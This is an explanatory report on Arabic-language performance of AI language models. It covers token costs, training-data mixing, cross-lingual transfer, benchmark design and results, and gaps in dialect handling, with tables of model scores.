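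The ratio depends on the text. Arabic does better on the declaration than on news with every tokeniser that both Serval and Câmara tested. This may be partly because news is full of foreign names, which become rare strings of letters in Arabic. The variety of Arabic matters less than one might expect. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) compared ten short requests, such as "Give three synonyms for the word fast", in several versions. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the ratio was 1.62 in MSA, 1.59 in Moroccan Arabic, and 1.86 in Moroccan Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. Ten requests are a very small sample, but they give no sign that Moroccan Arabic takes more tokens than MSA when it is written in Arabic script.

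The ratio of Arabic to English tokens can also fall without Arabic needing fewer tokens. As *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) points out, dividing by a tokeniser's own English count makes any tokeniser that handles English badly look better. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude models. According to *opus 4.7* (2026), a test on a personal blog, a new Claude tokeniser left Arabic counts unchanged but raised those for English prose by 31%. Serval found that the latest Claude tokeniser splits the English news sentences into 84,000 tokens, while the others use 52,000 to 54,000. A developer choosing between companies should therefore compare the price of processing a whole document.

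For most people the extra cost is small. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million tokens, Roy and colleagues put it at six cents per thousand Arabic requests. It grows in long jobs, where a program may resend the whole conversation at every step. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $4 per million once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Suppose that each step adds 5,000 tokens in English, or 7,600 in Arabic at the Gemma 3 ratio of 1.52. (Gemini and Gemma seem to share a tokeniser, because Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, got matching counts from them.) The bill for the input then looks like this:

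| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Step 26 | $0.26 | $0.40 |
| Step 27 | $0.27 | $0.82 |
| All 40 steps | $8.20 | $19.59 |

At step 27, the Arabic request passes 200,000 tokens and moves to the higher price, so it costs three times as much as the English one. The English conversation doesn't pass 200,000 tokens until step 41. Developers can avoid much of this cost by caching (storing) the repeated part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists new input at $8 per million tokens and cached input at $0.20. Output costs $40 per million, and caching doesn't reduce that.

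Speakers of some other languages have gained much less from the new tokenisers. Amharic, which has its own script, still needed 6.76 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2024 tokeniser. For Arabic, the token ratio is now a fairly minor part of the gap with English.

### Giving Arabic a bigger share of the mix

A fairer tokeniser doesn't add any Arabic text. If developers trained on everything they had collected, a model would see Arabic about as rarely as it occurs on the web. They can change this by drawing from some languages more often than their size would justify. A common rule gives language *l* the probability

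```
p(l) = n_l^α / Σ n^α
```

Here n_l is the amount of text in language l, the sum runs over all the languages, and the developers choose α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 each language's share is proportional to its amount of text, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares.

Take 1,000 units of English and 10 of Arabic. At α = 1, Arabic gets 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1% of the mix. At α = 0.3, the 1,000 becomes 7.94 and the 10 becomes 2.00, so Arabic gets 2.00 ÷ 9.94, or about 20%. But there are still only 10 units of Arabic to draw from. If the whole training run lasts for 1,010 units, the model meets the same Arabic text again and again:

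| α | Arabic's share of the mix | Passes over the Arabic text | Passes over the English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.5 |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but that further passes added less and less until they added almost nothing. Twenty passes are well beyond that point. The model may memorise particular Arabic pages while learning little more about the language, and it misses a fifth of the English. Developers therefore also collect more Arabic text or translate English text into Arabic.

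*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open-weight model for 70 languages, which its developers grouped by family and script. To weight each language when building the tokeniser, they multiplied its share of the data by a weight for its group, then divided the result by the total for all languages. A language's influence therefore did not depend only on how much data it had. They used the same groups to balance the pretraining text.

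### Many languages in one model

Even with unlimited Arabic text, Arabic would have to share the model's parameters with other languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau et al. trained models of one size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, because the model could apply what it had learned from related ones. Each addition after that lowered accuracy, which averaged 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this the curse of multilinguality and found that a bigger model could reduce it.

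Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the competition probably matters much less in a frontier model. It still matters in models small enough to run on a phone or a school computer. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, and about half a billion of them (15%) only represent the 262,000 individual tokens in its vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary would free some of those parameters but split text in many languages into more tokens.

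Differences in training text still show up in the results. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores closely followed the logarithm of each language's share of the web (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match), so going from 0.01% to 0.1% goes with about the same improvement as going from 0.1% to 1%. On that scale Arabic, at 0.65%, is closer to German, at 6%, than to languages with very little web text. Newer models are also closing the gap for low-resource languages. The work companies choose to put into a language matters too. Burkert and colleagues placed Arabic in their top group, above Czech and Indonesian, which have more web text, because all the big AI companies give Arabic special attention.

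### How English text improves a model's Arabic

The maths problem about Lloyd's hens shows how cross-lingual transfer works. To predict the right answer in English, a model needs parameters that convert 252 eggs to dozens and multiply by the price and the number of days. This arithmetic doesn't depend on English, so the model can use the same parameters once it can connect the Arabic question to the same quantities. It only has to learn from Arabic text how to understand the question and phrase the answer.

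A model can connect Arabic with English through digits, computer code and web addresses, which look the same on pages in both languages. Translations and mixed-language pages put the same content side by side, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours in any language. Some of these connections arise by accident. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, note that many supposedly monolingual datasets contain other languages, and that many people used Mistral's models in languages the company didn't claim to support.

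Transfer from English works best for mathematics, programming and widely known facts. A sorting algorithm works the same way whatever language the user speaks, and a model can learn about photosynthesis from the many English texts on it. Most translated benchmarks test these subjects, which helps explain why the best models score almost as well in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as in English.

### Do models work through English?

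Researchers have found that models trained mostly on English text do something like translating an Arabic question into English, solving it there and translating the answer back, though the process is less literal than that.

Peppin and colleagues write that a model's internal "concept space" is more oriented towards English than towards other languages, and one of the studies they cite is *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) by Wendler et al. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces a prediction only after the last one. Wendler et al. converted the internal state after each layer into the word it would have predicted. They used Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on about 90% English text, and gave it tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the most likely word was often the English one, though the prompt contained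 no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last layers. Wendler et al. concluded that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, which is a weaker claim than that the model translates everything into English.

For Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same internal components represented "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and separate ones chose the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "small" with the one for "hot", the model answered "cold" in the right language each time. English still had some advantage, because the shared components had stronger direct links to English output than to French or Chinese output.

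Neither study included Arabic, and both used models that are now old. They still give reason to worry that a model relying on English concepts might merge Arabic's separate words for a father's brother (*'amm*) and a mother's brother (*khal*) into "uncle". Burkert and colleagues tested 35 sentences with mismatches of this kind, including family terms, in seven languages other than Arabic, and found that current frontier models had largely overcome them. The models had more trouble with sentences about two people of the same sex, where only the situation shows who "he" or "she" is. After the round trip, they had kept the action but often lost track of who did it.

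### Reasoning in English

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), Qi et al. asked such models questions in several languages and found that the models often reasoned in English instead of the user's language. Prompting them to use the user's language made the reasoning readable to the user but led to more wrong answers. Further training on just 100 examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

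Developers have to choose whether a model reasons in English or Arabic. English reasoning tends to be more accurate, and it is cheaper because companies usually charge for reasoning as output and the same steps take fewer tokens in English. But a pupil in Amman who wants to see how a model arrived at 735 dollars then gets an explanation in a foreign language. A model could reason in English and then explain the steps in Arabic, though the Arabic explanation might not match the English reasoning. The loss in accuracy from reasoning in Arabic may also be smaller now than in 2025, as models have improved a great deal since.

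### What doesn't carry over

A model can know a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. Goldman et al. tested this in *ECLeKTic* (2025) with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They asked models about each fact in its original language and in the other 11, without letting them look anything up. The best model answered fewer than half of these questions correctly in both the original language and the other one. Arabic wasn't among the 12, but Arabic Wikipedia also has many articles about people and places with no English article.

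General knowledge also sometimes fails to carry over. *Room for AI improvement in Arabic, Chinese and other languages*, a newspaper report by Combs, describes a 2025 study led by Abu Dhabi's AI university that tested 10 models on 6,600 pairs of questions, each pairing an English question with its equivalent in one of 16 languages. Models did worse on science and technology in Arabic, Amharic and Yoruba. In Chinese, accuracy dropped by nearly 60% on average. The researchers were developing a way to expose weaknesses between languages, so that figure is a poor guide to how often models get ordinary questions wrong, but it does show that failures occur even in a language with an enormous amount of text.

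Models are also weak on grammatical features that English lacks. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write sentences that depend on such features, kept the ones that were hardest for frontier models, and asked many models whether each sentence was correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two best models scored 0.41 on the MSA sentences, and many others did no better than chance. Their usual mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. The best models did catch ordinary errors reliably, and the two that led on MSA scored only 0.59 and 0.49 on the test's English sentences. Still, a model that writes fluent Arabic can be a poor judge of a pupil's grammar.

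Transfer helps least with things that English text doesn't contain. The exam rules of an Iraqi school, the reputation of a neighbourhood in Casablanca or the joke behind an Egyptian proverb may appear in a few Arabic pages or in none. A model can translate the proverb's words and still miss the joke, because nothing it learned from English explains it. A model that can search the web may do better if someone has written the answer down.

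Dialect words have the same problem. A model that has learned to solve the hen problem in English can do the sum in any variety of Arabic, but it can't learn from English or MSA that Moroccans say شحال (*shhal*) for "how much". It can guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence, and a frontier model will often guess right. Producing natural Moroccan is harder, because the model has to choose the Moroccan word when most of its Arabic training text uses the MSA one.

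## How far behind English are models in standard Arabic?

On translated exam questions, the best models are now almost as good in Arabic as in English. Global-MMLU is a benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 42 languages, and Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation for developers, reports how four Claude models do on it. In this table, 100% would mean that a model does exactly as well as it does in English:

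| Test language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

Arabic is level with Chinese in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and about a point behind it in the small Haiku 5.5.

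Even with percentages this high, a model can make noticeably more mistakes in Arabic than in English. Anthropic doesn't give the English scores, but suppose each model gets 90% of the English questions right. Fable 5.2 would then get 89.6% right in Arabic and make about 4% more mistakes than in English. Haiku 5.5 would get 86.9% right and make about 31% more mistakes. In Yoruba, Haiku 5.5 would make more than twice as many mistakes as in English.

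The test conditions also favoured the models. Anthropic ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, so someone using a faster or cheaper setting may see a wider gap. It also excluded questions that a model left unanswered or that safety filters blocked. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind a score. That maximum is larger than Fable 5.2's shortfall in Arabic, so the order of the languages above 99% means very little.

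### How the gap closed

An older table from Anthropic, covering models from 2024 and 2025, shows how recent this is:

| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 84.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 96.9% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 78.9% |

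Some of the improvement down the table comes from model size, since Haiku models are small and Opus models are large. But between two Haiku models, Arabic still rose from 84.7% to 96.6%. The two tables use different translations of the same exam. Professional translators produced the version in the older table, while Global-MMLU's Arabic started out as machine translation. The switch probably explains little of the rise, because Spanish went through a similar switch and gained only 3.5 points.

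Small models from other companies also show a gap. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b at 77.4% in English and 74.1% in Arabic in October 2025. That puts Arabic at about 96% of English, close to Haiku 5.5, though on a different translated exam. When a translation step came first, the model scored 77.8% on the Arabic questions and 78.2% on the English ones. So most of the gap seems to have come from reading Arabic, since the model could answer nearly as many of the questions once they were in English. (The English score also moved by 0.8 points, although English questions need no translation, so differences of under a point are probably noise.)

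### An American exam in Arabic

Global-MMLU is a translation of MMLU, an English test from 2020 with 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. Some sections are explicitly American, such as those on US history and US accounting. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, first translated the whole test with Google Translate. They avoided language models because these tend to favour their own output, which could have given the translating model an advantage in the test.

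They then paid professionals to correct the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. The professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, 38.5% of those they reviewed. This implies that they reviewed only about 2,000 of the 14,000 questions in each language. Much of the Arabic version is apparently still Google's translation.

Singh and colleagues had at least three people read each of 2,850 English questions from the exam. The readers judged that 28% required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Western culture made up 86.5% of the culture labels and Middle Eastern culture 2.7%. In one subject, "Moral Scenarios", test-takers must apply the moral standards of the United States.

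A high Arabic score on this exam therefore mainly shows that a model can answer questions in Arabic about science and American subjects, where cross-lingual transfer works best. The English questions and answers have been online for years, so a model may even have been trained on them and could then recognise the Arabic version of a question it had memorised in English.

Model rankings can also depend on the choice of questions. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language and found an average of 5.7 changes from the whole-sample ranking when they used only the culturally sensitive questions, and 3.4 when they used only the neutral ones.

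Bad translation, by contrast, makes a model's Arabic look worse than it is. If the translator confuses two technical terms, the marked answer may no longer be correct, and a model loses the point however good its Arabic is. Even professional translations contain errors, and native speakers had to correct almost half of the Arabic school maths problems. But Fable 5.2 scores only slightly lower in Arabic than in English, so translation errors can't have lowered its score much.

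### Exams written in Arabic

One way to avoid these problems is to use exams written by Arab schools and authorities. Koto, Li and colleagues did this for *ArabicMMLU* (2024), having ten native speakers copy multiple-choice questions and answer keys from public websites over two months. They left out questions that needed a picture or a table. *ArabicMMLU* has 14,575 questions in MSA, mostly from primary school to university level, but also from driving tests and a bar exam. About 58% are in subjects that often have specifically Arab content.

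Native exams have faults too. Two native speakers checked 100 of the questions and found that the answer key was right for 96% of them on average, so scores above 96% would mean little. The test also covers countries very unevenly, with 6,053 questions from Jordan and 104 from Saudi Arabia. The eight named countries don't include Iraq, Algeria or Sudan. A model's "Arabic" score on this test therefore largely reflects its performance on Jordanian exams.

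OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 72.5% on ArabicMMLU, compared with 80% on a translated Arabic MMLU. ArabicMMLU may be harder, or wrong answer keys may have lowered GPT-4's score by several points. The gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 knew less about the Arab world than about America, because its ArabicMMLU score was lower in science and mathematics (70.2%), where answers don't depend on the country, than in the humanities (73.2%).

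Later tests have reused questions from ArabicMMLU. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 exam questions in 44 languages for *INCLUDE*, about 40% of them from existing benchmarks, including ArabicMMLU. Because of this overlap, a model's Arabic scores on the two tests are not fully independent evidence of its ability.

### Is it the language or the knowledge?

A native exam has no English version, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the Arabic or didn't know the answer. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English, then gave models both versions. Every prompt named the country, so a question about a speed limit or the voting age had the same right answer in both languages.

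The new test has 9,459 Arabic questions, half of them Jordanian. The table covers questions that need regional knowledge. The last column is the accuracy in Arabic minus the accuracy in English, averaged over 22 models:

| Country | Questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 659 | +0.1 |
| Palestinian territories | 134 | −0.3 |
| Jordan | 2,471 | −0.4 |
| Qatar | 275 | −0.6 |
| Morocco | 193 | −2.6 |
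| United Arab Emirates | 77 | −3.5 |

The average gap across the six countries is −1.2 points. If every question counts equally, it is about −0.5, because the two biggest gaps come from small sets of questions. On this evidence, asking about Jordan in Arabic rather than English makes almost no difference.

The average may combine gains for some models with losses for others. Across all 91 languages in the test, the four commercial frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on such questions in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight versions tested did better in English. Arabic could well follow the same pattern, with strong models doing better in Arabic and small ones doing worse.

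The English versions also have translation problems. Language and linguistics is the biggest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions, and a question about the spelling of an Arabic word may make no sense in English. Nobody fully checked GPT-5.5's translations. Any errors lower the English scores and make Arabic look better by comparison, whereas in Global-MMLU they lower the Arabic scores. Both tests find a small gap despite these opposite biases, which is reassuring, although the first result is for Claude models and the second is an average over many weaker ones.

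What the models lack is local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues separated regional facts that English reference works document well, such as major wars and capitals, from facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and minor historical figures. Accuracy in the original language was much lower for the second group:

| Model | Well documented in English | Mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|
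| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 80.0% | 57.0% |

These are averages over all 91 languages, so the figures for Arabic may differ. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into groups, although its labels matched those of human annotators on about 80% of a sample of 100.

Romanou and colleagues counted the regional facts on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language, so asking again in English would not help. These made up 13.6% of the regional facts in the whole test, 19.5% of the Egyptian ones and 37.5% of the Qatari ones.

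The Qatari figure may be unreliable because it comes from only 259 questions, and on about a third of them the models did significantly worse than guessing. Models that simply didn't know the answer would score near chance, so lower scores mean that many models chose the same wrong answer, either because they share a misconception or because the answer key is wrong.

### Questions written by a model

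Translating or collecting exams takes a lot of work, so some researchers have language models write the questions. In *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 Arabic benchmarks and found this approach in tests of science, law, reading and factual accuracy. Some of the same researchers built one such test, 3LM, which combines real Arabic exam questions on science and ones generated using Alibaba's Qwen3.

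This is a cheap way to write questions on subjects with few Arabic exams, but their quality depends on what the model has learned. If Qwen3 has never learned how Yemeni farmers classify soils, it is unlikely to write a good question about that. Its phrasing of questions and answers may also give related models, such as other Qwen models, an unfair advantage. Human reviewers can remove false or clumsy questions, but they can't easily spot the ones the model left out.

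Alzubaidi and colleagues recommend using test material originally written in Arabic, with a cultural review. One public ranking of models on Arabic has already replaced its translated exams with ArabicMMLU and other tests. But a comparison with English requires the same questions in both languages, so researchers still need some translation.

### Knowing facts and knowing grammar

A model can pass an exam in Arabic without knowing much about Arabic itself. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tried to test knowledge of the language directly. Five experts in Arabic linguistics wrote original questions, and a senior linguist checked them. The final set had 150 questions, 30 for each of five skills, including morphology (how words are formed from roots) and syntax (how sentences are put together). The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning first.

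The researchers tested 35 models, all small or medium-sized. These are the results for the two best, which are both Arabic-centric, and for a larger general model from Alibaba:

| Skill | Yehia-7B | ALLaM-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 86.7% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Grammar | 80.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Morphology | 80.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 70.0% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
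| Syntax | 53.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Average | 74.0% | 74.0% | 60.7% |

No model scored above 60% on syntax. With 30 questions per skill, the difference between 53.3% and 60% is two questions, too few to show which model is better. Yehia's drop from 86.7% on spelling to 53.3% on syntax is ten questions, which is harder to attribute to chance, though the syntax questions may have been more difficult.

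Zbib and colleagues conclude that many models do well on knowledge tests through memorisation or pattern recognition, without really understanding Arabic. Their best example is Hala-9B, which slightly beat Yehia on ArabicMMLU (65.6% against 64.9%) but scored only 54.7% on the language test. But the two tests ranked models similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.88, so Hala looks like an exception.

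The scores also don't show that these models are worse at grammar than ordinary Arabic speakers. The researchers kept only questions that a group of native speakers without specialist training found challenging enough, and they report no human score. Many educated Arabs would presumably get some of the syntax questions wrong too.

AraLingBench includes no frontier models and no English questions, so it can't show how the best models' Arabic compares with their English. On Burkert and colleagues' test of difficult sentences, the two models that scored highest in MSA did better in English. The sentences differ between the languages, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but even very good models seem to judge difficult Arabic grammar less reliably than English grammar.

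### What exams leave out

People mostly use chatbots to write, explain and look things up, and none of the multiple-choice tests above covers that directly. A model that can pick the right definition of inflation from four options may still write a stiff or confusing explanation of it for a 14-year-old. Alzubaidi and colleagues counted the Arabic datasets available for different kinds of task up to early 2025:

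| What the datasets test | Number | Coverage, in the survey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and academic exams | 8 | Strong |
| Culture and dialects | 7 | Strong, but uneven |
| Answering questions about a text | 5 | Moderate |
| Translation and other writing tasks | 4 | Moderate |
| Reasoning in several steps | 3 | Limited |
| Invented or false statements | 3 | Limited |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 3 | Limited |
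| Law | 2 | Limited |

The table has no row for tool use, in which a model operates other software. The survey also lists gaps in conversations with several turns, sarcasm, text that mixes Arabic with English or French, and facts that change over time. About a quarter of the benchmarks were wholly or partly closed, so other researchers could not fully repeat the results.

English has no such shortage, because most of the well-known tests were first written in English. The Arabic versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, are translations that appeared later and contain nothing specifically Arab. They are still useful for comparing models' performance in the two languages, since maths and code hardly depend on culture.

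Arabic is no longer badly short of exam questions compared with Mandarin. Researchers published a native Chinese counterpart to MMLU in 2023, a year before ArabicMMLU, and INCLUDE-2.0 has 12,425 questions in Chinese and 9,459 in Arabic. It has 24,102 in Persian, which has far fewer speakers than either. Arabic mainly lacks tests of other kinds of work.

### Writing, long texts and false statements

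Researchers have begun to test how well models write Arabic. Human markers are slow, so many benchmarks use another language model as the judge. BALSAM, a collection of 52,000 examples that includes summaries and creative writing, compared such a judge with people and found correlations between 0.82 and 0.98. That is good agreement, but Alzubaidi and colleagues found that most other benchmarks had not checked their judges on Arabic. A judge that is weak on difficult grammar could give full marks to a text that an Arabic teacher would correct.

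*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, includes translation out of Arabic, and the results differ enormously between models. The columns give the language of the translation:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 62.5 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 18.3 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

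Poor Arabic can't explain all of this. Claude Sonnet 4 understood the Arabic well enough to score 73.2 in English, yet it scored only 18.3 in Spanish, where it is strong. It may have stopped early or failed to follow the instructions. A model can also do well on short Arabic questions and still fail with a long document. Gemma 3 27B, which scored almost nothing here, averaged 60% in the original languages of INCLUDE-2.0. All five models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

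There is also little evidence on how often models make false statements in Arabic. One test, AraHalluEval, has people check answers to 300 questions and summaries of 100 articles. It separates false claims from claims that the source article doesn't support, which matters to a student who asks for a summary of a chapter. A larger test, Halwasa, has 10,000 sentences that OpenAI models wrote and 200 people checked, but its makers have not released it. Alzubaidi and colleagues found no standard test of factual accuracy in Arabic, so scores from different studies are hard to compare with one another, let alone with English scores.

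### Where Arabic is level

The best models do practically as well in MSA as in English on short questions about science, mathematics and widely known facts. Small models still score a few points lower in MSA, which matters to a school that can only afford a small one. Even the best models are probably weaker at judging difficult Arabic grammar. They also often fail on local facts in both languages, so switching to English wouldn't remove this disadvantage for an Egyptian user.

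There is too little evidence to say how far Arabic is behind English on long documents, extended conversations, tool use and factual accuracy in open-ended answers. Scores of 99% on a translated exam are no reason to assume that models do equally well in both languages on these tasks. A company that wants to use a model for customer service in Arabic would learn more by testing it on a few hundred of its own customers' questions and having native speakers mark the replies.

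## How much worse are models in the spoken dialects?

An Arab company's customers often write to it in dialect, and on the phone they almost always speak it. To serve them, a model has to understand written dialect, write it, and understand it when spoken. The best models now understand written dialect about as well as MSA, though they do moderately worse in Moroccan. They are less reliable at writing in a particular dialect. Speech is harder still, and even good speech recognisers make roughly three times as many mistakes in dialect as in MSA.

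### School maths in five dialects

Maths problems are a good test of understanding because the sum stays the same when the language changes. Abo Mokh and colleagues gave the 250 problems in their benchmark, DAR-MGSM, to eleven models. This is the percentage that seven of them solved:

| Model | MSA | Jordanian | Emirati | Egyptian | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
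| Qwen-3.6 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.6 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 84.4 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 73.6 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| Atlas-Chat-9B | 66.0 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-5.4 solved 14 fewer problems in Moroccan Arabic than in MSA, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 92 fewer. Bad translations can't explain Qwen's drop, because GPT-5.4 solved most of the same Moroccan problems.

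Translation errors may explain some of the smaller differences. The three strongest models all did better in Jordanian and Emirati than in MSA, so the MSA version, which had needed the most corrections, may still contain faulty problems. If it does, the MSA scores are too low, and GPT-5.4's real loss in Moroccan is closer to the nine-point gap between Moroccan and Jordanian. The Saudi scores are also oddly low compared with the Emirati ones. Native speakers of Palestinian Arabic did the final check of the Saudi and Moroccan versions, and they could have missed mistakes in either.

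Atlas-Chat-9B, which its developers adapted to Moroccan, is ten points behind Qwen2.5-7B in MSA but twenty points ahead of it in Moroccan. This suggests that small models do poorly in Moroccan largely because they were trained on so little of it. General models are catching up, though. The newer Gemma 4 4B beats Atlas-Chat-9B in every variety.

The strongest models would probably score higher in normal use, because Abo Mokh and colleagues switched off reasoning for GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.6 and the Gemma 4 models. These models could still write out steps in their answers. Reasoning might also narrow the gap between varieties, because it gives a model a chance to catch a misread phrase. When the researchers reviewed wrong answers in Jordanian and Emirati, the most common fault was a misread relationship, such as a percentage or the word "double". Some Emirati answers went wrong after a model had started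 reasoning in Chinese.

### When Lloyd becomes Metwally

The hen problem is set in Toulouse and uses dollars, unlike the problems an Egyptian pupil would find in a textbook. Abo Mokh and colleagues therefore made a second version of the problems with local names, places, currencies and digits. In the Egyptian version, Lloyd becomes Metwally, who lives in Cairo and sells his eggs at 5 pounds a dozen, and the answer is still 735.

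Averaged over all the models and varieties, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. GPT-5.4's accuracy did not fall, but that of Jais 2 8B, an Arabic-centric model, dropped from 66.4% to 53.2% in Egyptian. The researchers also changed one kind of detail at a time. In Egyptian, changing only the currencies lowered the models' average accuracy by 2.5 points, while changing only the names did not lower it. In MSA, where the currency stayed in dollars, changing only the names lowered it by 2.5 points. The pattern is unclear, but the drops are well above the 0.2 points by which the average varied when the models answered identical questions again.

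Local details also helped on some problems. In 3,582 comparisons, the Gemma 4 models solved 180 problems only in the foreign version and 136 only in the local one. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model can change its answer when asked the same question twice. Still, a small model's score on translated problems slightly overstates how well it would do on the problems Egyptian pupils bring home.

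### Following a conversation

Everyday conversation relies more on local words and customs than maths does. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* describes ArabCulture-Dialogue, a test with 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 Arab countries. Each dialogue exists in both MSA and its country's dialect. The model reads a conversation, such as one about a wedding, and must pick which of three replies fits local custom.

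| Model | MSA | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA-9B (Arabic-centric) | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Hala-9B (Arabic-centric) | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 35.4% |

The two large models did equally well in both versions, while SILMA, Hala and Gemma lost between five and seven points in dialect. Qwen3-8B showed no gap only because it scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Naming the country and region helped the small models. Hala-9B's dialect score rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, almost its MSA score without that context.

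Real messages may be harder for models than these dialogues. The annotators translated the dialect versions from MSA, and some of the translations still follow MSA phrasing. They also followed a guideline, whereas people texting a friend make typos and leave things half said. An OpenAI model drafted the original dialogues, which could have helped GPT-5, but Gemini did just as well without that advantage.

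### Asked for dialect, answering in MSA

The same researchers asked models to translate the dialogues from MSA into each country's dialect. They measured how dialectal the results were with ALDi (Arabic Level of Dialectness), a program that scores a sentence from 0, for pure MSA, to 1, for strong dialect. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) treats a sentence above 0.11 as containing a little dialect, above 0.44 as mixed and above 0.77 as mostly dialect. Even the human translations into dialect averaged only 0.61, presumably because the dialects share many everyday words with MSA.

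In this table, the last column is an overall mark out of 5, which GPT-5 gave as the judge:

| Translator | Dialectness | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.61 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 4.19 |
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic-centric) | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| Hala-9B | 0.06 | 1.76 |

Hala-9B picked the right reply in 73% of the dialect conversations, but when it had to write in dialect, it mostly wrote MSA. Its writing scored 0.06, close to the 0.03 that human-written MSA gets.

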